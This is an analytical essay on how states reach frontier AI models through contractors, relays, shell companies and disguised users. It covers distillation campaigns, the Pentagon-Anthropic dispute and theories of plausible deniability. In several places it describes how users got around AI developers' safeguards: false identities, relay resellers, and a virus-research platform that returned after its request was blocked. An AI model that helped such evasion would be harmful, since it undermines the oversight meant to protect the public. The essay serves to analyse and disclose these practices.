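The drug-research company WuXi AppTec has gone furthest in challenging its listing in court. The Pentagon said the company was indirectly owned by a state body and "indirectly affiliated" with the PLA. WuXi AppTec sued in June, calling the claims inaccurate and unsupported, and in August a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the listing. The judge said the Pentagon could list the company again if it explained its evidence accurately (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026). The Pentagon took WuXi AppTec off the list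 in November, "without prejudice to relisting", according to China's state-run Global Times (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026). The June total of 188 companies is therefore out of date.

O'Keeffe points out that military-civil fusion could theoretically justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. A list based on that policy alone would not distinguish regular PLA suppliers from companies that have never bid for a PLA contract. Contract records, such as those showing iFlytek Digital's 20 awards, are much better evidence, although they cover only what the PLA chose to publish.

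### Weapons work behind a borrowed identity

Some people working on weapons used an American model directly and misled its developer about who or where they were. Anthropic described several such users in September 2026. It gave no confidence level for its conclusions in the three cases below and named no company behind any of them.

GTG-17001, a user in China, claimed to be a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that wanted to sell a naval weapons system to the PLA, but it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation. The user had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and then criticise it as a hostile reviewer. The claim made the requests look innocent because an American manufacturer has an ordinary reason to ask about American weapons. GTG-1002's invented security firm also served to make its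 requests look innocent.

The case also shows how AI could help companies bid in the procurement system CSET studied. Much of the work of winning a military contract is paperwork, and a small company with a good model could produce as much of it as a large one. Anthropic does not say whether anyone submitted the proposal.

As far as Anthropic reports, GTG-17002 involved no company. The user built software for planning attacks on air defences and at one point changed the default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Account data and conversations linked the user, whom Anthropic calls a defence researcher, to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. If the researcher did the work for the academy, the state was acting directly, not through a contractor. The user also connected the software to a model running on an internal network, so the software may have remained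 in use after Anthropic banned the Claude accounts.

The Russian group GTG-27005 is the closest of the three to a deniable private channel. Anthropic describes it as a small team of freelancers, "not a Russian state entity", who worked on software for armed drones and hid their location to get access to Claude. They had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre and claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify the funding, and freelancers looking for work have a reason to exaggerate their official backing.

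Even if the claims were true, Russia would not automatically be responsible for what the team did, because funding alone meets neither test of control. A state could pay for such work and leave the details to the team. Anthropic found nine accounts connected with the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. A developer that checked these customers would have found real people with real civilian work.

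## Relay services and shell companies that resell access to American models

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives national security as the reason. Middlemen serve the customers Anthropic turns away. Many of them run relay services, also known as "transfer stations", which pass users' requests to a model through the relay's own accounts. Relays sell to anyone who pays, so a government ministry can easily use one.

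### What a relay hides

A relay's customer sends a request to the relay's server, which forwards it to the model's developer through one of the relay's accounts and returns the answer. The developer sees an account name, a payment and a network address, all of which come from the relay or its suppliers. One account can carry many people's requests, so the developer may not know how many users are behind it.

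The developer can usually still read the request, which sometimes reveals who the user is. In one case, Anthropic found that an account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The account used a random email address and connected through the United States, so only the application pointed to the laboratory.

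The relay's operator can see both the customer and the request. Anthropic says some operators secretly save the exchanges and sell them to AI companies as training data. A government agency that used a relay to hide from an American developer could therefore end up giving its questions to a business that sells them.

Other businesses supply the relays. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some acquire accounts in bulk, some resell unused quotas, and others broker identities or process payments. Some accounts use credentials stolen from real companies, so an investigator who follows the name on an account may find a victim instead of a culprit. Legitimate routing services, which are popular with programmers in the United States and Europe, also pass requests to many companies' models, but illicit relays do so without the developers' permission.

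Many relay customers have nothing to do with a government. A Chinese app studio used relays to run more than 20 dating apps on which Claude impersonated real people. The studio deceived at least 25,000 users in two weeks, with no sign of any motive but money. Using a relay shows that someone wants to avoid a developer's rules, but it is very weak evidence that a state is involved.

### The copying allegations against seven companies

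Chinese AI companies also use relays for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

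In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, and said it had "high confidence" in attributing the campaigns to them.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's answers and used Claude in its AI research |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Answered its own customers with Claude and kept some exchanges for training |
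| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Also forwarded customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to prepare and judge training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Ran its customers' saved conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | Not stated | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors |
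| MiniMax | No figure | Not stated | Ran a relay through a shell company |

Stan (2026) calculated in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that these add up to roughly 190 million exchanges. The totals are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time.

Alibaba, which is suing over its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Its traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Competitors who buy access from the same suppliers would leave the same pattern in a developer's logs, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the three companies coordinated.

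Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names five of the same companies and adds StepFun, but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies say the companies copied OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude, and that copying is the core of how they develop AI.

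The advisory is useful support, but it may not be fully independent because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. It also contains at least one mistake. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a number of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. OpenAI had made its own accusation against DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to Congress, which Yusuf Mahmood cited in written testimony to a House committee.

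The companies have said little in response:

- Alibaba did not immediately reply to a request for comment on Anthropic's figures, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).
- None of the six companies in the American advisory answered questions from the technology news site that published The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).
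- DeepSeek had said earlier that its V3 model learned from data collected on the web and that it had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models, Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* noted.

Responding to accusations about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also said that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. An embassy spokesman called the American advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

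The ministry has a point that distillation is common. Fortune asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins, and noted that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. These points affect how wrong the copying was, but they don't cast doubt on whether the companies did it.

### The shell company behind a relay

Anthropic says that MiniMax built its own relay and ran it through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose its parent. The shell company sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect users' exchanges with American models for training.

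That conclusion about the relay's purpose is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic bases it on the relay offering no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. But people in China can easily get Chinese models elsewhere, so a relay run only for profit might also offer only American ones. Anthropic does not name the shell company or explain how it linked the company to MiniMax, and MiniMax's silence about the American advisory is not a response to this allegation.

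Anthropic does not allege any state role. The arrangement hides a private company, MiniMax, and its customers from Anthropic. Those customers may not know that a competitor of Anthropic owns the service. The arrangement would hide a state just as well. If an official used the relay, Anthropic would see only an account. Investigating the account would lead it to a shell company, and it would have to find that company's beneficial owner to learn that MiniMax was involved. Even then, the official's identity would still be in MiniMax's customer records.

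### Officials who reached Claude by accident

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly turned their products into relays without telling customers. People who sent a request to Moonshot's Kimi model sometimes received an answer from Claude instead. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek forwarded requests from some people who used its models through programming tools such as Claude Code.

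Some of the customers worked for governments or handled their data. Anthropic describes these cases:

- A user "likely affiliated with the PLA" uploaded surveillance footage of one person to what they thought was Kimi and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites.
- An IT operator was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. The requests, which DeepSeek forwarded, exposed working credentials for a government database.
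- Engineers were building a case management system for a city police force in China. They used DeepSeek to write a tool that compared people's movements with police records.

Anthropic says these users didn't know their requests went to Claude, though it also says it does not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers. The requests suggest that it hadn't, because a military user who knew would have had good reason not to show an American company which cameras watch Chinese military sites.

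A state can therefore use an American model by accident. This makes deliberate use harder to detect, because the two can look the same to the developer. In both cases, military surveillance data arrives through fraudulent accounts that a private Chinese company controls. If Anthropic is right, the user behind the requests from Chengdu had chosen a Chinese model and got an American one because Moonshot wanted training data. An analyst who saw only those requests could easily conclude that the PLA had gone through Moonshot to get to Claude.

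The Russian case also does not show that Russia's defence ministry sought access to Claude. Anthropic does not say who employed the IT operator, who could have been a contractor.

In June 2026, Hunt.io found a Hong Kong server where hackers were using Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. If DeepSeek was already forwarding such requests then, some of the hackers' prompts may have reached Claude. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek covers only two weeks in July, and nobody has reported a connection between the server and the forwarding.

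### China's regulator investigates

Beijing's reaction is the strongest evidence that it did not order the forwarding. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned all seven companies after Anthropic's September report, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported this, citing people with knowledge of the matter. When Stan wrote about it on 22 September, the regulator had questioned staff at both companies and decided no penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

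*媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says the Chinese government feared that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had exposed military, police and corporate data to the Americans. Sputnik took this from Western technology media, so the article adds no independent confirmation, and it doesn't mention the Russian defence data.

The investigation doesn't rule out state involvement in some of what these companies did. One agency may not know what another has arranged, and officials could have encouraged the copying without knowing that it would involve customers' secrets. The investigation doesn't focus on Alibaba, whose campaign was much larger, which suggests that the regulator is more concerned about data going to an American company than about Chinese companies copying an American model. But the regulator's job includes policing data that leaves the country, not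 enforcing Anthropic's terms of service.

### A research platform that came back within days

Anthropic's clearest case of people at military institutes deliberately using a reseller involves a grant application for virus research. In May 2026, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with the application, which proposed altering a virus to give it new or stronger properties. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military research institute. Such research can lead to vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

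Anthropic found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries that Anthropic doesn't name and where it doesn't offer its service. The platform hid its users' locations, and its developers bought their own access to Claude from resellers.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected with the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using new subscriptions under new identities to continue building the platform. The scientists could still reach Claude through other providers, and the platform could also send biology requests to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit papers on the same virus research, though the filter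 had blocked every request connected with the original application.

The bans failed because the platform didn't depend on any particular account. Mali's surveillance system survived a ban because Claude had already written the code, but these scientists needed a model every day. The platform mainly sold them uninterrupted access, and losing an account was an ordinary business problem for its operator.

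The platform's developers called the scientists customers and worried about how often Claude refused their requests. This suggests they were running a business, and Anthropic reports no evidence that a ministry commissioned the service. The platform hid its users from Anthropic, but it gave their governments no legal distance from the research, because a military institute's staff may be part of the state whatever software they use.

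Anthropic sees this and four other biology cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls. The cases show that scientists at state institutions do so, but they are much weaker evidence that governments organise it. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A scientist who wants help with a grant application has a reason to use a relay without being told to.

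### From commercial copying to state direction

In the i-Soon case, American prosecutors described officers who named targets, supplied a password and paid for results. Comparable evidence that a state directed one of these operations would be an official's request to copy a particular model, a contract for access to Claude, or payments from a ministry to a relay. No one has published such evidence.

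The published evidence mostly fits a commercial motive. The companies targeted skills that sell, such as programming and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic attributed MiniMax's earlier campaign partly by matching its timing to the company's public product plans. MiniMax would have had little reason to follow those plans if it had been working mainly for a ministry. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, as a company racing its competitors would.

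Zhipu's campaign is the hardest to classify because a model that is good at finding software flaws would be valuable both to Chinese intelligence agencies and to any company that sells AI to programmers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of American models, and it turned to models with weaker safeguards when Anthropic's Fable proved too difficult. Anthropic does not allege that an intelligence agency asked for the campaign.

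NSA, CISA and FBI say that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that the agencies allege only awareness, not direction, and hedge even that. In Maurer's terms, a government that knows and does nothing is sanctioning the conduct, which is the loosest of his three relationships. Mahmood warned Congress that such methods could eventually involve substantial support from China's national security agencies, but that is a prediction, not evidence about the 2026 campaigns.

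Awareness alone wouldn't make China responsible under international law, since attribution requires instructions, direction or control. Even proof of an order might not be enough, because a state must also breach an obligation it owes, and it is far from clear that copying a model in violation of a company's terms of service does that.

### What a state gains without giving an order

China's armed forces benefit from successful copying of American models whether or not anyone in government asked for it. PLA units already request DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in their tenders, and no American company can cut off a copy that runs on military computers. A relay gives a state access to the newest American model, but the developer can ban its accounts and may read its prompts. A copied model is probably less capable, but the state can keep it indefinitely and use it privately.

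How much the copying helps is uncertain. In an April 2026 memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios said it lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies, and its account of the campaigns doesn't include the experiments.

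Copying also saves computing power, which matters to companies that cannot freely buy the best American chips and may have to rent them abroad. A government that mainly wants strong domestic AI has little need to direct companies that already want the same thing, so it can truthfully say that it gave no instructions.

Two private Chinese companies apparently forwarded this material to Anthropic to improve their chatbots, and that is the one part of this that clearly hurt the Chinese state. Anthropic now knows something about cameras outside PLA sites, a city's police software and the credentials for a Russian government database, which an American spy agency would have had to work hard to learn. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

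## How the United States and its allies use private firms

American agencies also reach frontier models through private companies, usually under contract and with the developer's agreement. On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that included bombing several sites in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation (republished in To Vima, 2026). Its unnamed sources said the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir, an American data company whose tools the military and federal police commonly use. An Anthropic spokesman would not discuss specific operations but said every use of Claude, in business or government, had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Palantir did not immediately respond.

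Axios had two sources of its own, but Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's account (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). A court order from a later dispute adds some support. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a March memorandum in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in combat systems "during a time of active military operations". The quoted passages don't name Venezuela, but a senior official had already told Axios that Anthropic had asked about the Maduro raid. The evidence that Claude played some part in an American operation is therefore strong, and the link to Venezuela is fairly well supported.

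Nobody has said publicly what Claude did in the raid. The Journal noted that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted. The published evidence doesn't show whether Claude contributed to any of those deaths.

The United States announced the capture and is legally responsible for its soldiers' actions, so Palantir's involvement did not make the raid deniable. But Palantir did stand between Anthropic and the people using its model. Scientific American reported that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that the question signalled disapproval.

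When a relay resells access to a model, the developer can usually still read the requests, but the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. Anthropic's reports on misuse rely heavily on its logs, so the absence of the US military from those reports is no evidence about how it uses Claude.

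The Journal noted that Anthropic's usage guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. The military had looser terms. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can pick and attack targets without a person deciding. Nothing published shows that the raid broke these terms, and Michael called the use "clearly permitted" in his memorandum.

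### Anthropic engineers at the NSA

On 4 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and hacking. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the engineers were adapting models for particular tasks and helping the agency use Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking, in offensive cyber operations. One source said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The Financial Times could not establish whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only with preparation. *US spy agency using Anthropic AI tech for cyberwar* (Glenton 2026) quotes the report at length.

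Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive hacking, although Glenton cites the public guidelines to suggest that the company was breaking its own rules. A better criticism is that Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of foreign spies who hack with Claude, while the public learned about the work of Anthropic's own engineers from unnamed sources.

The timing was also odd, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a national security risk in March. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that the NSA had reportedly arranged an exemption, and that contractors with security clearances have always worked beside the operators in such programmes.

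Maurer would call this delegation, as with the cleared contractors at US Cyber Command. It gives the United States skill but no legal distance from the operation. If Anthropic's engineers helped break into an Iranian network under the NSA's direction, their work would count as American conduct even under the strict test of effective control. The NSA can deny an intrusion because its operations are secret, and using a contractor doesn't make denial easier. If Iran identified an Anthropic engineer among the intruders, that would suggest the US government was involved. Identifying an i-Soon employee is much weaker evidence of Chinese government involvement, because i-Soon also broke into networks without orders.

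Other AI companies besides Anthropic are in this market. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had given Twenty, a Virginia start-up that builds AI hacking tools, a contract worth up to $12.6 million. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to identify infrastructure targets in China. OpenAI, Google and xAI also supply the Pentagon, but the announced uses of the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT are analysing documents, writing reports and supporting research. It is hard to judge the size of the market from these few examples, because offensive programmes are among the most secret in government.

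### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons alone and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

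The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. That would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying elsewhere.

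On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

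Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

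| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | A 2018 supply-chain law that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Finding on the risk | No reasonable basis to think Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Ample support for a risk that Claude would not work as needed |
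| Finding on the motive | Mainly punishment for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument, Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

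The appeals court looked further ahead, to the new versions of Claude that the Pentagon will need, each shaped by Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The judges said the company's motives didn't matter, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

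There is less evidence of past refusals than the appeals court's wording suggests. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The courts can reach different conclusions about the risk because the laws define it differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Michael's memorandum supports both accounts because it complains about both the contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

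Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was still in force when that article was published on 20 November.

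Anthropic and the Pentagon both had strong reasons to fight over the wording, but even a contract on Anthropic's terms would have given the company little practical control. Its military policy was only a contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a journalist, or by asking Palantir.

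### NSO Group and the claim to immunity

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone. It says it sells only to government agencies, which S2T also sought as customers. Israel's defence ministry must license NSO's exports. Its customers have included American allies. A senior politician in Hungary's governing party confirmed in 2021 that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus. The FBI said in 2022 that it had bought a licence, but only to test the software.

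In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO in California for using its servers to send Pegasus spyware to about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments and so shared their immunity from lawsuits. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument. American law gives immunity to foreign states and their agencies. A company can count as an agency if it is an organ of the state or the state owns most of it. NSO met neither condition, regardless of what its customers did with Pegasus.

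The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the punitive damages, which made up almost all of the award, to about $4 million, and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

A state can deny using a firm if outsiders cannot show a link between them, but the firm has to show that link itself to share the state's immunity. When NSO was sued, it asked the courts to treat it as an agent of governments that it did not name. The US Justice Department pointed out to the Supreme Court that no foreign government had supported the claim. Any government that did so would have admitted to being a customer and lost its deniability.

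In 2000 another federal appeals court ruled the other way, letting an American security company share Saudi Arabia's immunity in an employment lawsuit because the company had been following Saudi orders. The company could name its client and prove its instructions, but that would not have been enough under the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule. If sued in California, i-Soon could not escape the lawsuit by proving that it had hacked for the Ministry of State Security.

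A firm's loss of immunity doesn't determine whether the state is also responsible. A court can make a firm pay damages for a break-in that international law also attributes to the government that ordered it. American law gives the US government's own contractors more protection. Since a 1940 Supreme Court decision, they have had a defence if they were carrying out the government's valid instructions. An American AI company sued over a covert operation might therefore want to prove that it was following government instructions, which the government would want to hide.

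### How far the American cases differ from the Chinese ones

Both the United States and China publish information about their military AI contracts. The Pentagon announced its agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, and the PLA published thousands of AI requests and contract notices. Neither country routinely discloses what its hackers do with the products.

Courts make a bigger difference. Anthropic's lawsuits made public Michael's memorandum, the negotiating emails and the terms on which the military used Claude. Comparable detail about i-Soon came from an anonymous leak and from foreign prosecutors. The Wall Street Journal reported on the raid, and the Financial Times, a British newspaper, reported on the NSA engineers, but both had to rely on unnamed sources.

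Anthropic could also refuse its government publicly and sue it. A Chinese company that refused to help an intelligence service might never be able to say so, because the National Intelligence Law imposes a duty of secrecy. But refusing had consequences for Anthropic, and if the appeals ruling stands, the next American supplier will know it can be shut out of military work for insisting on limits, even if it states them openly.

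The United States has also run covert campaigns through contractors. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines, and that the contractor General Dynamics IT had worked on the campaign. The campaign resembles the work of the influence firms that Anthropic exposed in 2026, except that a government later admitted to it. A senior Pentagon official acknowledged it to Reuters about three years after it ended.

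Responsibility is also unclear when the state acts openly. The United States is responsible under international law for what its soldiers did in Caracas. But Anthropic could not see the prompts, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has explained what Claude was used for. If a building had been misidentified, outsiders could not have told whether the model, Palantir's software or an officer's decision was at fault.

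## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases so far, the private party supplied something a state wanted, such as skilled staff, software or access to a model. Hiding the state's involvement was often a side benefit. The table below compares eleven cases and rates the evidence that a state ordered or steered the work, separately from whether the state benefited. "Strong" means evidence beyond motive ties a state body to the particular work, and "weak" means the case rests mainly on who would have wanted it.

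| Case | Who benefited | Private party | What AI supplied | How the link came out | Evidence of state direction | What survived exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Chinese police and intelligence | Contractor | Sorting of stolen email | Leaked files, then US charges | Strong for ordered break-ins, though untested in court; none for speculative ones | A smaller i-Soon and many rivals |
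| GTG-1002 | Probably the Chinese state | Disguise: an invented security firm | Most steps of the break-ins | Developer's monitoring | Moderate, mostly undisclosed | Operators whom nobody has named |
| GTG-20006 | Probably Russian intelligence | None known | Malware changes, phishing, data sorting | Developer's monitoring; Microsoft's investigation | Moderate | Unknown |
| Lakana 360 | Mali's intelligence service | Consultant | Design and code | Developer's monitoring | Strong, but from one source | The whole platform |
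| S2T | Unknown, perhaps a Gulf government | Vendor | Profiles, briefings, fake posts | Developer's monitoring; a 2023 leak | Weak | The company, after the 2023 leak |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russia and the Central African government | Local radio station | Scripts and posts | Researchers' tip to the developer | Strong | The station |
| Platform linked to BBS | Partly Malaysia's government | Vendor, which denies involvement | Voter profiles, fake news | Developer's monitoring | Weak | Unknown |
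| PLA suppliers | Chinese military | Vendors | Translation, analysis, decision support | The PLA's own notices | Strong for the purchases | The purchases |
| Copying of American models | Chinese AI firms; the state indirectly | Vendors, relays, a shell company | Answers to train on | Developers' monitoring | Weak; US agencies allege only awareness | Models already trained |
| Virus-research platform | Scientists, some at military institutes | Reseller | Help with applications and papers | Developer's safety filter | Weak | The platform, back within days |
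| Venezuela raid | US military | Contractor (Palantir) | Undisclosed | Unnamed sources in the press | Undisputed | The military's use of AI |

Radio Lengo Songo is the only case in the table in which the private party's main job was clearly to hide a state's involvement from the public. i-Soon supplied skills as well as deniability, and GTG-1002's invented firm only had to fool a model.

Exposure cost most operators some accounts and little else. i-Soon suffered the most, probably because of the leak.

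### Whether a denial has to be believable

The usual theory is that states act covertly so they can plausibly deny responsibility. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that this was rarely true even during the Cold War. They separate two questions that the theory conflates: whether outsiders can see a state's role, and whether the state admits it. Many operations considered successful were visible but unacknowledged, which Cormac and Aldrich call "implausible deniability".

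In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, the government's involvement "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". In a deniable one, people would probably suspect the government and might have some evidence, but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. S2T's customer is untraceable so far. i-Soon's hacking for the Chinese police is only deniable, because the company named police departments as customers on its own website. The PLA's purchases and the Venezuela raid are neither, because the governments announced them.

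Cormac and Aldrich argue that a denial nobody believes can still be useful because it lets both sides avoid a fight. When Britain ran a secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser knew who was behind it and sent the organisers a Christmas card. When dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, Moscow's refusal to acknowledge the deaths helped defuse the crisis. A state can also use an open secret to show an opponent that it is determined.

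The first benefit fits the hacking cases better than the second does. China denied any link to i-Soon, and Britain and the European Union then sanctioned the company, not the ministries that bought from it. There is little sign that any state in the table wanted its AI use noticed, though Tiffany Saade has suggested this about GTG-1002.

### What experiments show about denials

In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) tested the escalation argument by surveying Americans who had read a fictional news story in which ships that looked Iranian sank two American oil tankers. Some read that Iran had claimed the attack, and others that it had denied it. The denial lowered support for retaliation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. When the ships looked Qatari, the effect was about 50% larger, probably because a denial from a friendlier country seems more believable.

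The researchers then gave a third group much stronger evidence against Iran, including satellite images, witnesses and intelligence from several governments. The effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was not statistically significant by their standard. An implausible denial therefore seems to help most when the public evidence is weak, as it is in most of the AI cases because outsiders cannot inspect a developer's logs.

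Using a proxy seems to help a state less than one might expect. In *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, Williamson (2024) ran experiments on hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. Proxies modestly reduced how much Americans blamed the foreign government and weakened demands for sanctions on its leaders, but did not change support for more forceful responses.

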